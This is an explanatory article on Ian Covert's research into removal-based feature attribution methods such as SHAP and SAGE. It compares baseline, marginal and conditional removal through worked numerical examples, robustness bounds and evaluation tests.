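# Ian Covert on what feature attribution can and cannot reveal about models

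## What a feature attribution measures

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model by scoring how much each feature influenced the model's output or performance. A feature is a single input, such as a patient's age or one pixel of an image. People use the scores to debug models, to check whether a model depends on a sensitive attribute such as sex, and to look for real patterns in scientific data. There are many such methods, and two of them can give different scores for the same model and input.

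Ian Covert is a machine learning researcher whose work explains much of that disagreement. He earned his doctorate at the University of Washington under Su-In Lee, with the thesis *Transparent Machine Learning* (2023). According to his homepage, he was later a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University with James Zou and Tatsu Hashimoto.

Covert is best known for *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which showed that 26 published explanation methods all work by removing features from a model and recording what changes. Covert and his co-authors call these methods removal-based explanations. In their account, a score has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the features were removed and which change was recorded.

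### Running a model without one of its inputs

A model that predicts income from twelve census variables is a function of twelve numbers, and it has no output if one is missing. Replacing the missing number with zero does not solve this, because zero is also a value; zero years of schooling describes a person who had no schooling, not one whose schooling is unknown. The designer of a feature attribution method therefore has to decide how to simulate a feature's absence.

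Covert and colleagues describe that decision with what they call a subset function, F(x_S), where x is the input, S is the set of features to keep, and x_S are the values of those features. F(x_S) is a prediction that depends only on the kept values, so changing the absent values cannot change it. In most methods, F also gives the same prediction as the original model f when S contains every feature.

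Some well-known methods break the condition on absent values. Blurring part of an image leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so the output still depends on pixels that were supposed to be removed. LIME, a widely used method discussed below, has a version for tables that replaces a removed category with a different one, so the replacement depends on the original value. The authors argue that neither technique fully removes a feature.

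Training a separate model on each subset of features would meet the condition, but the predictions on partial inputs would then come from those models rather than from the model being explained.

### Three choices

In this framework, every removal-based explanation combines three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the results. The first two determine a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the features. The third reduces these numbers to something a person can read, usually one score per feature.

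Removal comes in many varieties, and three matter most. Baseline removal replaces absent features with fixed values. Marginal removal averages the model's output over values drawn from the data without regard to the kept features, and conditional removal averages over values that are likely given the kept features. Four familiar methods then look like this:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour explained | Summary |
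|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Baseline (zeros) | One prediction | Change when one feature or patch goes |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over a dataset | Change when one feature goes |
| LIME (for images) | Baseline (for example, grey pixels) | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted additive model |
| SHAP | Conditional in the original definition, marginal by default in the software | One prediction | Shapley value |

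Researchers developed occlusion for image-recognition networks and, separately, permutation tests for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The course slides *Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) compare the two. Both remove a single feature and measure the resulting change. They differ only in what replaces the feature and which quantity they measure.

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, so researchers can also use the framework to create new methods. Covert and colleagues built and tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

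### The Shapley value

With twelve features there are 4,096 subsets, and nobody can take in 4,096 numbers. The most popular way to condense them comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how to divide a joint profit among the members of a group. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Put the employees in some order, let them arrive one at a time, and credit each with the rise in profit on arrival. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For features, the value function takes the place of profit:

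φ_i(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and d is the number of features. The first bracket is the fraction of the d! feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. The scores add up to the difference between the value with all features and the value with none (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same score (symmetry), and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero (the dummy axiom). If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores (additivity).

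A small example shows how the choice of summary affects a feature's score. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 with no features and 0.9 with all of them, and three features carry identical information, so any one of them is enough to reach 0.9. The table also includes the Banzhaf value, a summary that averages a feature's contributions over all subsets with equal weight.

| Summary | Score of each feature | Sum |
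|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full set | 0 | 0 |
| Add one feature to the empty set | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.133 | 0.4 |

The actual change is 0.4, and only the Shapley values add up to it. Occlusion and permutation tests remove one feature at a time, which makes all three look useless because the other two always compensate for the missing one.

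Covert and colleagues give similar reasons for preferring the Shapley value, which divides up the whole change and accounts for redundancy and interaction between features. By their own analysis, though, the other three summaries in the table also satisfy symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity. Of the four, only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, so the case for it rests heavily on wanting scores that sum to a total. Covert and colleagues concede that a user might reasonably prefer the Banzhaf value's substitute for efficiency, under which a feature made by merging two others receives the sum of their separate scores.

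The choice of summary matters more for some datasets than for others. Covert and his coauthors compared explanations of 256 individual predictions from a census income model and found that Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values, and similarly close to the scores from adding or removing single features. The summaries differed more on images of handwritten digits. When the removal technique approximated conditional removal, taking out one pixel hardly changed the model's loss, probably because pixels are strongly correlated, and the resulting scores were mostly noise.

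Advocates of the Shapley value admit that it has two drawbacks. The first is the amount of computation it takes, because the number of subsets in the formula doubles with each added feature. In their course slides *Shapley values*, Covert and Lee (2022) put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, software estimates the scores, for instance by sampling a moderate number of orders or by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of subsets. The regression method links SHAP to LIME, because LIME's additive model yields exactly the Shapley values when the subsets are weighted in one particular way and there is no penalty on the size of the coefficients.

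Covert and colleagues also cite a 2020 user study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP's charts than simpler explanations, and found the charts more mentally taxing. They treat this as a trade-off between completeness and simplicity, and accept that an incomplete explanation may be more useful if its users understand it properly. Their suggested remedies include scoring groups of features or naming only a few important ones.

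### What the axioms do not settle

The axioms are a guarantee about the value function, not about the model. Chen and colleagues title a section "Machine learning models are not coalitional games" and warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model.

The confusion is most harmful with the dummy axiom, which gives a zero score to any feature that never changes v(S). A feature the model never uses can still get a nonzero score, though many people think the axiom rules this out. For example, a model might use body mass index but not weight. Under conditional removal, learning a person's weight changes which values of body mass index are likely, which changes the average prediction, so weight gets a nonzero score. Marginal removal gives weight a score of zero, and both methods satisfy the same axioms.

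The uniqueness theorem determines the scores only after a value function has been chosen. A different value function gives different scores, which the theorem justifies equally well. Any argument for a particular value function therefore has to be based on what the user wants to know. As Covert and colleagues write, "No single set function provides the 'right' approach to model explanation".

### Which behaviour to explain

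The value function depends on how features are removed and which model behaviour is explained. The choice of behaviour gets less attention, but it can reverse the sign of a feature's score.

Suppose a model has only one feature, which moves its predicted probability of class 1 from 0.5 to 0.9 for a person whose true class is 0. Because there are no other features, this feature's Shapley value is just the change it makes to the value function. If the value function is the prediction, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4.

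Suppose the value function is instead the negative log loss, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and the minus sign makes higher values better. The probability of the true class, class 0, fell from 0.5 to 0.1, so the score is ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or about −1.61. Both scores are correct. The feature raised the model's output but made its prediction worse, so it would be a mistake to read +0.4 as a sign that the feature helped.

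A third option is the loss over a whole dataset. Suppose the feature makes the same move from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten people. If nine of them belong to class 1, each of the nine contributes ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, about +0.59, the tenth contributes −1.61, and the average is about +0.37. If only five belong to class 1, the average is about −0.51. The prediction scores are +0.4 for all ten people in both cases. People often rank features across a dataset by the average absolute size of their SHAP scores, which here would be 0.4 whether the feature made the model better or worse.

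*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced a method for this third option called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). Its value function measures how much a set of features reduces the model's average loss compared with always predicting the mean output. The SAGE scores are the Shapley values of that function, so they add up to the model's total predictive power. SAGE as defined differs from the original SHAP in only one of the three choices, the behaviour it explains.

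By additivity, a SAGE score is also the average of the loss scores for individual examples, as in the ten-person case. Covert and his coauthors use a sampling algorithm that estimates this average directly, and they found that calculating a score for each example first took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

Covert and colleagues tested whether the scores track predictive power. For each of five datasets, they drew several thousand subsets of features, trained a new model on each subset, and correlated the model's performance with the sum of its features' scores. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to the highest on the other two. It only slightly outperformed plain permutation tests, with 0.994 against 0.992 on bank marketing data and 0.487 against 0.486 on the digit images. Retraining a model without each feature in turn did far worse on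 some of the data, with a correlation of −0.45 on the digits, where removing one pixel makes no difference to a newly trained model. The test also reflects information in the data more than the behavior of the model being explained, because it uses retrained models instead of that model.

SAGE looks more distinctive as a way to detect faults. Covert and his coauthors took a working model of bank marketing data and corrupted one feature at a time in the test set. When they shifted the month by one, its SAGE score dropped well below its level on clean data. Changing the units of call duration from minutes to seconds or hours also changed that feature's score. With an ideal model and conditional removal, SAGE scores under log loss or squared error cannot be negative, so a clearly negative score points to a fault in the model, the data or the approximation.

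The approximation deserves some suspicion because Covert and his coauthors define SAGE with conditional removal but compute it with marginal removal, which is much easier. They acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information each feature carries less.

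## Three ways to remove a feature and what each one shows

SHAP and SAGE are both defined with conditional removal, but their software uses marginal removal by default. When features are correlated, this substitution can shift credit between a feature the model uses and one it ignores.

As before, S is the set of kept features. S̄ is the set of absent ones, r is a baseline input that the user chooses, X is a random input from the data, and E stands for an average. In this notation, the three kinds of removal are:

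- Baseline: F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)
- Marginal: F(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]
- Conditional: F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Baseline removal needs only one run of the model. Marginal removal replaces the removed features with values from random rows of data, while conditional removal uses only rows that match the input on the kept features.

### One model, four sets of scores

Take the model f = 2x1, which ignores its second feature, x2. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1, 1) the model predicts 2.

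| Removal | Neither feature | Only x1 | Only x2 | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Conditional | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Baseline (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (0, 0) |

Marginal and conditional removal differ in one entry, the value when only x2 is present. Marginal removal ignores the correlation and averages over all values of x1, which gives 0. Under conditional removal, x2 = 1 implies an average x1 of 0.8, so the expected prediction is 1.6. Feature x2 therefore adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after x1, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.8. Feature x1 adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.2.

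For a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores are 2 − ρ and ρ. They equal the marginal scores when the features are independent and approach an even split as the correlation approaches 1. Conditional removal can also give nonzero scores when the prediction equals the average. For the input (0, 1), both are 0, and marginal removal scores both features 0. Conditional removal gives x1 a score of −0.8 and x2 a score of +0.8, because the expected prediction given x2 alone is 1.6, and adding x1 brings it back to 0.

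The two baselines give different scores because they compare the input with different points. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the prediction by 2, all of it through x1. The baseline (1, 0) already has the input's value of x1, so the prediction does not change and neither feature gets any credit. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that marginal scores are the average of the baseline scores over many baselines from the data.

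### Conditional removal and the laws of probability

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues base their argument for conditional removal on what a supervised model is meant to estimate. Given the input, a classifier estimates the probability of an outcome, and a regression model usually estimates the average outcome. Covert and colleagues propose reading F(x_S) the same way, as an estimate of the outcome given only the kept features. The estimates for different subsets of features must then be consistent with one another.

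Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% chance of default for homeowners in a certain job and 30% for renters in that job, and 75% of people in the job own their homes. If we don't know whether someone in the job owns or rents, the prediction has to be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. Marginal removal instead uses the homeownership rate among all applicants. If that rate is 50%, it gives 20%, which is inconsistent with the model's other predictions and the 75% homeownership rate in the job.

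Covert and colleagues call a way of removing features consistent with a data distribution if the resulting estimates obey two laws. One is countable additivity, under which the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. The other is Bayes' rule, which they state as P(A | B) = P(A, B) / P(B). Their Proposition 6 covers classifiers and Proposition 7 covers regression models. In both cases, for any distribution q, there is exactly one consistent way to extend a model to partial inputs:

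F(x_S) = E_q[ f(x_S, X_S̄) | X_S = x_S ]

If q is the real distribution of the data, this formula is conditional removal.

However, the propositions leave the choice of q open. Baseline removal is consistent with what Covert and colleagues call a constant distribution, in which every feature always has its baseline value. Drawing each absent feature separately is consistent with a distribution in which all features are independent. Marginal removal is consistent with the real distribution only if the features are independent. The argument for conditional removal therefore assumes that the real distribution is the natural one to use. It also assumes that a partial prediction should estimate the outcome, which someone who only wants to know how a program responds to its inputs has little reason to accept. Covert and colleagues note that consistency does not make the predictions correct.

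Their second argument comes from information theory. Assume that a classifier is optimal, meaning that its output is the true probability of each outcome given the input. Conditional removal then yields the true probability given the kept features, which is the best prediction anyone could make from them. The average log loss of that prediction is the uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains once X_S is known, written H(Y | X_S). If the value function is the negative of this average loss, then

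v(S) = −H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S) − H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome before any feature is known, which is the same for every subset. I(Y; X_S) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features in S reduces that uncertainty. SAGE scores would then divide up the information the features carry about the outcome. For a single prediction, the corresponding quantity is the logarithm of p(y | x_S) / p(y), which measures how much less surprising the actual outcome y becomes once the features in S are known.

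Covert and colleagues admit that the assumption of an optimal model rarely holds. They defend the interpretation as an approximation, since standard training pushes a model towards the optimal predictor. One of their results does not need the assumption. If the value function measures how well the partial predictions match the model's own full predictions, conditional removal gives the information that features carry about the model's output. If the model is poor, this may differ greatly from the information the features carry about the outcome.

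Covert and colleagues also draw on psychology to support conditional removal. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1982 that people who imagine undoing a bad event tend to replace its surprising parts with something more likely. Conditional removal similarly weights alternative values by how plausible they are. This similarity is much weaker support than the propositions, and Covert and colleagues call their review of the psychology far from comprehensive.

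### Marginal removal and the inputs of a program

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP's marginal approximation was right and its conditional definition wrong. They worried that other researchers were "improving" the software by making it match the definition more closely.

Their simplest example is like f = 2x1 above, but with two features that are always equal. Conditional removal gives the ignored feature half the credit, and marginal removal gives it none.

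Janzing and his co-authors then distinguish a feature in the world from the number someone enters into the program. A person's real weight may have complicated causal links with their real height, but the program's output depends only on the numbers it receives. To find the effect of one number, they imagine setting it by hand. This gives no information about the other numbers, so those keep their usual distribution. Averaging the output over that distribution is marginal removal, and the argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

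*InstaSHAP* (2025) later objected that this covers only what causes the model's output, not what causes the real outcome. Janzing and his co-authors had already stated that limit, so the objection matters mainly to people who want to learn about the world from a model.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated correlated data with three and ten features and smartphone recordings of human activity. For the recordings, they repeatedly picked four features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They treated a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean as the correct score, and marginal removal came closer to it than conditional removal did. But for a linear model that quantity is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments show how far conditional scores depart from marginal ones and give no independent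 reason to prefer either.

### Baselines and axioms about the model

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) restated axioms about the value function as axioms about the model f. The dummy axiom then requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes f. Affine scale invariance means that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its score. Under demand monotonicity, if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it must never lower the feature's score. They proved that the Shapley value with baseline removal is the only method that satisfies these three axioms together with linearity and symmetry, under minor technical conditions.

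Conditional removal can violate demand monotonicity. One of their examples is f = 100x + y, where the inputs (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. The conditional score of y is about +16.1 for the input (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1). Raising y increases the output but turns y's score negative, because y = 0 occurs only alongside x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the prediction is high.

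Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, yet conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that an auditor checking a model for fairness could see a large score for a forbidden feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The sizes of the scores in this test may be unreliable, because they estimated the conditional averages from matching rows of data and found that tiny amounts of noise could change the results completely.

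A baseline also lets the user choose a relevant comparison. For someone whose loan application failed, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on things they cannot change, such as age. Those features then score zero, so the explanation focuses on what the applicant could do differently. Similarly, the baseline (1, 0) gives x1 a score of zero in the example with f = 2x1. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no choice is compelling. In that case, they suggest averaging over random baselines, which amounts to marginal removal when the baselines come from the data.

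### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the application, because marginal scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data. They tested this on one task suited to each kind of score.

For the first task they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional one. This was almost inevitable because the model was linear in the log odds of default, and for such a model the marginal score is the change that comes from setting a feature to its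 mean. The test shows that a person who wants to move this model's output should use marginal scores, but not that real applicants could change one feature while leaving the rest alone.

The second task used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores. This is better evidence than the loan test because neither attribution method was used to decide which genes were correct. However, the test covers only one simulated outcome and a linear model.

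The researchers also got this benefit without conditional removal by using an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Marginal scores for that model recovered more of the true genes than marginal scores for the lasso, and about as many as conditional scores did. Estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

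The same paper contains the best-known example of an attribution method giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and their co-authors used US health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, conditional removal gave it credit and reduced the importance assigned to the other features, while marginal removal gave it no credit.

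Sundararajan and Najmi consider such credit an error. Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied that it could be useful for detecting bias. A lender might remove a protected trait from a model but leave in correlated features that can stand in for it, and a conditional score for the missing trait could expose this. They added that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find these stand-ins.

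Both sides have a point, because an auditor may want to know whether a model's predictions vary with a protected trait or whether the model uses the trait directly. If x2 in the example with f = 2x1 is a protected trait, its conditional score of 0.8 correctly indicates that predictions vary with it, while its marginal score of 0 correctly indicates that the model never uses it. An auditor cannot tell from a conditional score alone whether a model uses the trait directly or relies on something correlated with it.

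### Covert's position

*Explaining by Removing* favours conditional removal. Covert and colleagues call consistency with the true data distribution "the natural choice", and recommend it for finding hidden influences and discovering real-world relationships. But they concede that it may make a feature look important even when the model does not use it. Citing Janzing and his co-authors, they write that other kinds of removal may be preferable for users who care more about the model's mechanism.

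In the 2022 survey, Covert, Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee recommend conditional removal for questions about a model's informational dependence, meaning which features carry information about its predictions. They recommend marginal removal for questions about its functional form, meaning which features the formula uses and how. They also see marginal removal's ease of estimation as an advantage.

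This looks like a change of emphasis, in which an earlier concession became one of two recommendations. The survey does not withdraw the propositions about consistency. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both *Explaining by Removing* and the paper with Janizek, so they evidently saw no conflict between favouring conditional removal for some purposes and letting the application decide.

The survey is more critical of a single fixed baseline, which it calls hard to justify. In its example, a linear model makes a prediction for a man from his height, weight and gender, and the prediction is explained using a baseline of all zeros. If the data code men as 0, gender scores 0. If the data code men as 1, and the model's coefficients change to match, gender scores −10. The predictions are identical in both cases, but the score changes because zero has a different meaning.

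The example shows the danger of using zeros out of habit. It is consistent with Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem, because their scale axiom requires the user to recode the baseline along with the data. A baseline of averages solves the coding problem for linear models, but it represents a person who is half male and half female. In images, any pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit, however much it matters.

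The choice of removal method can have a large effect on the scores. In the census income experiment from *Explaining by Removing*, replacing features with averages and most common values gave very different scores from the other methods. Marginal removal and two approximations of conditional removal gave relatively similar scores. Covert and his co-authors suggest this may be because the features don't depend strongly on each other, or because the model didn't capture the dependence. The choice between marginal and conditional removal matters more when features are strongly correlated.

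### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, agree with Covert that the value function matters more than the Shapley axioms, but they are less satisfied with conditional removal. They show that for the model f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, with two standard normal features, the conditional scores contain extra terms that depend on the correlation between the features. With a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1, 0), the conditional scores are 1.4 and −1.2. Their alternative replaces the conditional average with a different projection that accounts for dependence, and it gives scores of 1 and 0. They call this "arguably more faithful" to the formula, but acknowledge that nobody has formally defined this kind of faithfulness.

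They also show that conditional removal alone does not explain why unused features get credit. In one example, the model is f = X1 + X2, and a third feature, which the model ignores, has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. Shapley values that divide up the variance of the model's output give the unused feature 16% of the total. Proportional marginal effects, a different summary that also uses conditional averages, gives it nothing. *MinShap* (2026) argues that Shapley values are not enough for selecting features, because redundant ones still get credit, as in the earlier example of three identical features. A user who wants to find redundant features may therefore need a different summary as well as a suitable kind of removal.

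Other recent work also divides the removal methods by purpose. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), conditional removal is the relevant choice for asking which features carry information under the process that generated the data. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package by Martin Jullum and colleagues, is more critical of marginal removal and warns that its scores can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. One reason is that marginal removal creates off-manifold inputs, which are combinations of values that rarely occur. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) rejects both kinds of removal because they ignore causal links between features.

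In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a simpler variant that draws each absent feature independently. This variant produces even more unrealistic inputs than marginal removal does, so the clearest explanation is not necessarily the most reliable.

Papers don't even agree on which method is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says conditional removal "has become standard", while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software packages use marginal removal. These statements can both be true if the first describes research papers and the second describes everyday use. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) respond with a ten-item reporting checklist and ask researchers to state the assumptions behind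 their scores. Without those details, a reader who sees "SHAP values" for f = 2x1 cannot tell whether to expect (2, 0) or (1.2, 0.8).

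## Unrealistic inputs and the problem of testing an explanation

Baseline and marginal removal mix values from different sources, so they can create off-manifold inputs, such as a two-year-old with a university degree. A feature's score may then depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur.

Suppose two features are always equal, either both +1 or both −1, with equal probability. One model is f = x1. A second model, g, matches f everywhere except at the impossible input (1, −1), where its output is 10 higher. Both models predict 1 for the input (1, 1).

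| Model and removal | Neither feature | Only x1 | Only x2 | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| g, marginal | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | (3.5, −2.5) |
| f or g, conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

When marginal removal keeps x1 = 1 and draws x2 from the data, it runs the model on (1, −1) half the time and on (1, 1) the other half. The outputs of g are 11 and 1, which average to 6. Feature x1 therefore adds 6 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, while x2 adds 0 if it comes first and −5 if it comes second. Conditional removal never runs the model on (1, −1), because x1 = 1 implies x2 = 1.

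The marginal scores for g correctly reflect that the function responds to x2. An engineer would want to know about the jump if a data-entry error or a change in the population could separate the two features. But the same scores are misleading about the model in use, because its users get exactly the predictions that f would give them, and x2 never pushes the output down in a real case.

Marginal removal can't avoid this problem without losing its main advantage. The models x1 and x2 also agree on every real input, but marginal removal gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. It can only distinguish them by evaluating them on inputs that never occur.

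### How far the scores can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived general limits on how much scores can change. Write φ(f, x) for the list of scores that model f gets at input x, and d for the number of features. For Shapley values, two models f and g satisfy

‖φ(f, x) − φ(g, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × (largest gap between the outputs of f and g)

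For baseline and marginal removal, the largest gap is taken over all inputs, including impossible ones, while for conditional removal it is taken only over inputs that can occur in the data. In the example above, the largest gap over all inputs is 10, so the marginal scores could differ by up to 28.3, though they actually differ by 3.5. The gap over inputs that can occur is 0, so the conditional scores must be identical.

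Lin and colleagues say a method has strong implementation invariance if it gives the same scores to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Weak implementation invariance guarantees the same scores only when the models agree on every possible input. Only conditional removal guarantees the strong version. This matters for security because Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can modify a model to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. Christopher Frye and colleagues later found that conditional removal can expose this reliance.

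Changes to the input favour the other methods. For two inputs x and x′, the limit is

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × C × ‖x − x′‖

With baseline or marginal removal, C equals L, the most the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. With conditional removal, C is L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features can shift as the kept features change. M is 0 for independent standardised features. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, their formula gives an M of about 1.05, so a classifier whose output never exceeds 1 has a C of about L + 2.1. At a correlation of 0.99, C rises to about L + 10, and at 1 the formula gives no finite limit.

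Simulated data with four features supported both results. Lin and colleagues compared two logistic models with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) when the first two features were identical. Conditional scores were almost the same for the two models, while baseline and marginal scores could differ greatly. This contrast shrank as the researchers lowered the correlation between those two features. When they perturbed the inputs instead, conditional scores changed the most. All the observed changes were below the theoretical limits, often far below, and the researchers call the limits conservative.

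They also tested whether smoother models have more stable scores. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made Shapley scores less sensitive to input noise on a dataset of 4,898 wines, under all three kinds of removal. It had a similar effect on three image datasets, where they tested only baseline removal. On the wine and digit data, the scores were also more stable when the researchers measured correlation instead of distance, which suggests that the improvement there wasn't only due to smoother models having smaller scores. Heavy weight decay reduced the accuracy of the largest image network.

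In a final test, they randomised each network's weights layer by layer. On the wine data, the removal-based scores lost nearly all correlation with the original scores. Two gradient-based methods still had a correlation of about 0.5 after the whole network was randomised. This is a minimal test, since passing it shows that the scores depend on what the model learned but not that they describe it correctly.

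### Estimating conditional removal

The limits for conditional removal assume exact calculation, which is rarely possible. For each subset of features, it requires the average prediction over rows of data that match the input on the kept features, and there may be few such rows. Chen and colleagues point out that very few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the only match may be the person whose prediction needs explaining. Accepting heights within 0.025 feet gives more matches, but it requires a definition of similarity, and matches still run out when there are many features.

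Another option is to assume that the data follow a normal distribution. This makes the calculation fast but can give badly biased scores if the assumption is wrong. More flexible approaches train additional models or change how the original model is trained:

| Approach | What it learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Likely values of the absent features | Reusable for any model of the same data | Hard to train and check; needs many runs of the original model |
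| Surrogate model | The original model's prediction with some features hidden | One extra model and one run per subset | Its errors are hard to detect |
| Training with missing inputs | The outcome with some features hidden | Needs no second model | Cannot explain a model someone has already trained |
| Separate models | The outcome from one subset at a time | Each model has a simple task | Needs a model per subset, none of them the original |

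A surrogate F is trained to minimise the average of ℓ(F(X_S), f(X)), where ℓ is a loss such as squared error and S is a random subset. For the model g above, a surrogate given x1 = 1 with x2 hidden always has a target of 1, because the training data never include (1, −1). Covert and colleagues proved that, for standard losses, the best possible surrogate gives exactly the conditional average. Training with missing inputs uses the real outcome Y as the target instead of f(X). Both results require S to be chosen independently of the input, a condition that some published methods break.

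Chen and colleagues consider generative and surrogate models the most promising options and suggest that surrogates may work better in practice. They also warn that nobody can measure the error directly on real data, because the true conditional averages are unknown.

In their census income experiment, Covert and colleagues dealt with this by using separate models as a stand-in for the truth. The data had only twelve features, so they could train a model for every subset. They combined six ways of removing features with five summaries to get 30 explanation methods. On average, surrogate explanations were closest to those from the separate models by both correlation and squared error. Marginal removal was sometimes competitive but usually less close. However, the surrogate had more outliers, so it occasionally made large errors. These errors matter more when explaining a single loan decision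 than when averaging over thousands of people.

The stand-in is not the original model, so the comparison shows only that two flexible ways of estimating conditional removal tend to agree, not that either is accurate.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN, a newer option pretrained on synthetic tables. The paper reports that TabPFN often beat existing methods when it ran a separate regression for each subset, especially if the model being explained was smooth. It did worse as a single surrogate for all subsets, probably because its pretraining data rarely had whole columns missing.

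### Tests that share a removal method

Researchers can't look up the correct attribution for a complex model, so they usually test explanations by removing features again. The deletion test removes features from most to least important and tracks how the model's output changes. The insertion test, as Covert and colleagues ran it, removes the least important features first. The score for each test is the area under the resulting curve.

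Both tests therefore require a choice of how to remove features, just as the explanations do. To see how much this matters, Covert and colleagues explained an image classifier's loss on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They scored explanations on 100 digits, changing only how the test removed pixels. Because they measured loss, a good explanation should have a low insertion score and a high deletion score. The table compares Shapley values based on zeros with Shapley values based on a surrogate model:

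| How the test removes pixels | Insertion, zeros | Insertion, surrogate | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces them with zeros | 0.134 | 0.347 | 10.286 | 4.443 |
| Uses the surrogate model | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.466 | 3.151 |
| Uses a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.690 | 3.728 |

Zero-based explanations clearly do best when the test uses zeros, and surrogate explanations when it uses the surrogate. However, Shapley values based on marginal removal had an insertion score of 0.125 in the zero test, about as good as the zero-based ones.

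The digits show why this happens. The empty space at the top of a 4 matters because it distinguishes the 4 from a 9. Those pixels are already zero, so a zero-based explanation gives them no credit, and an explanation that highlights them scores no better on a zero-based deletion test.

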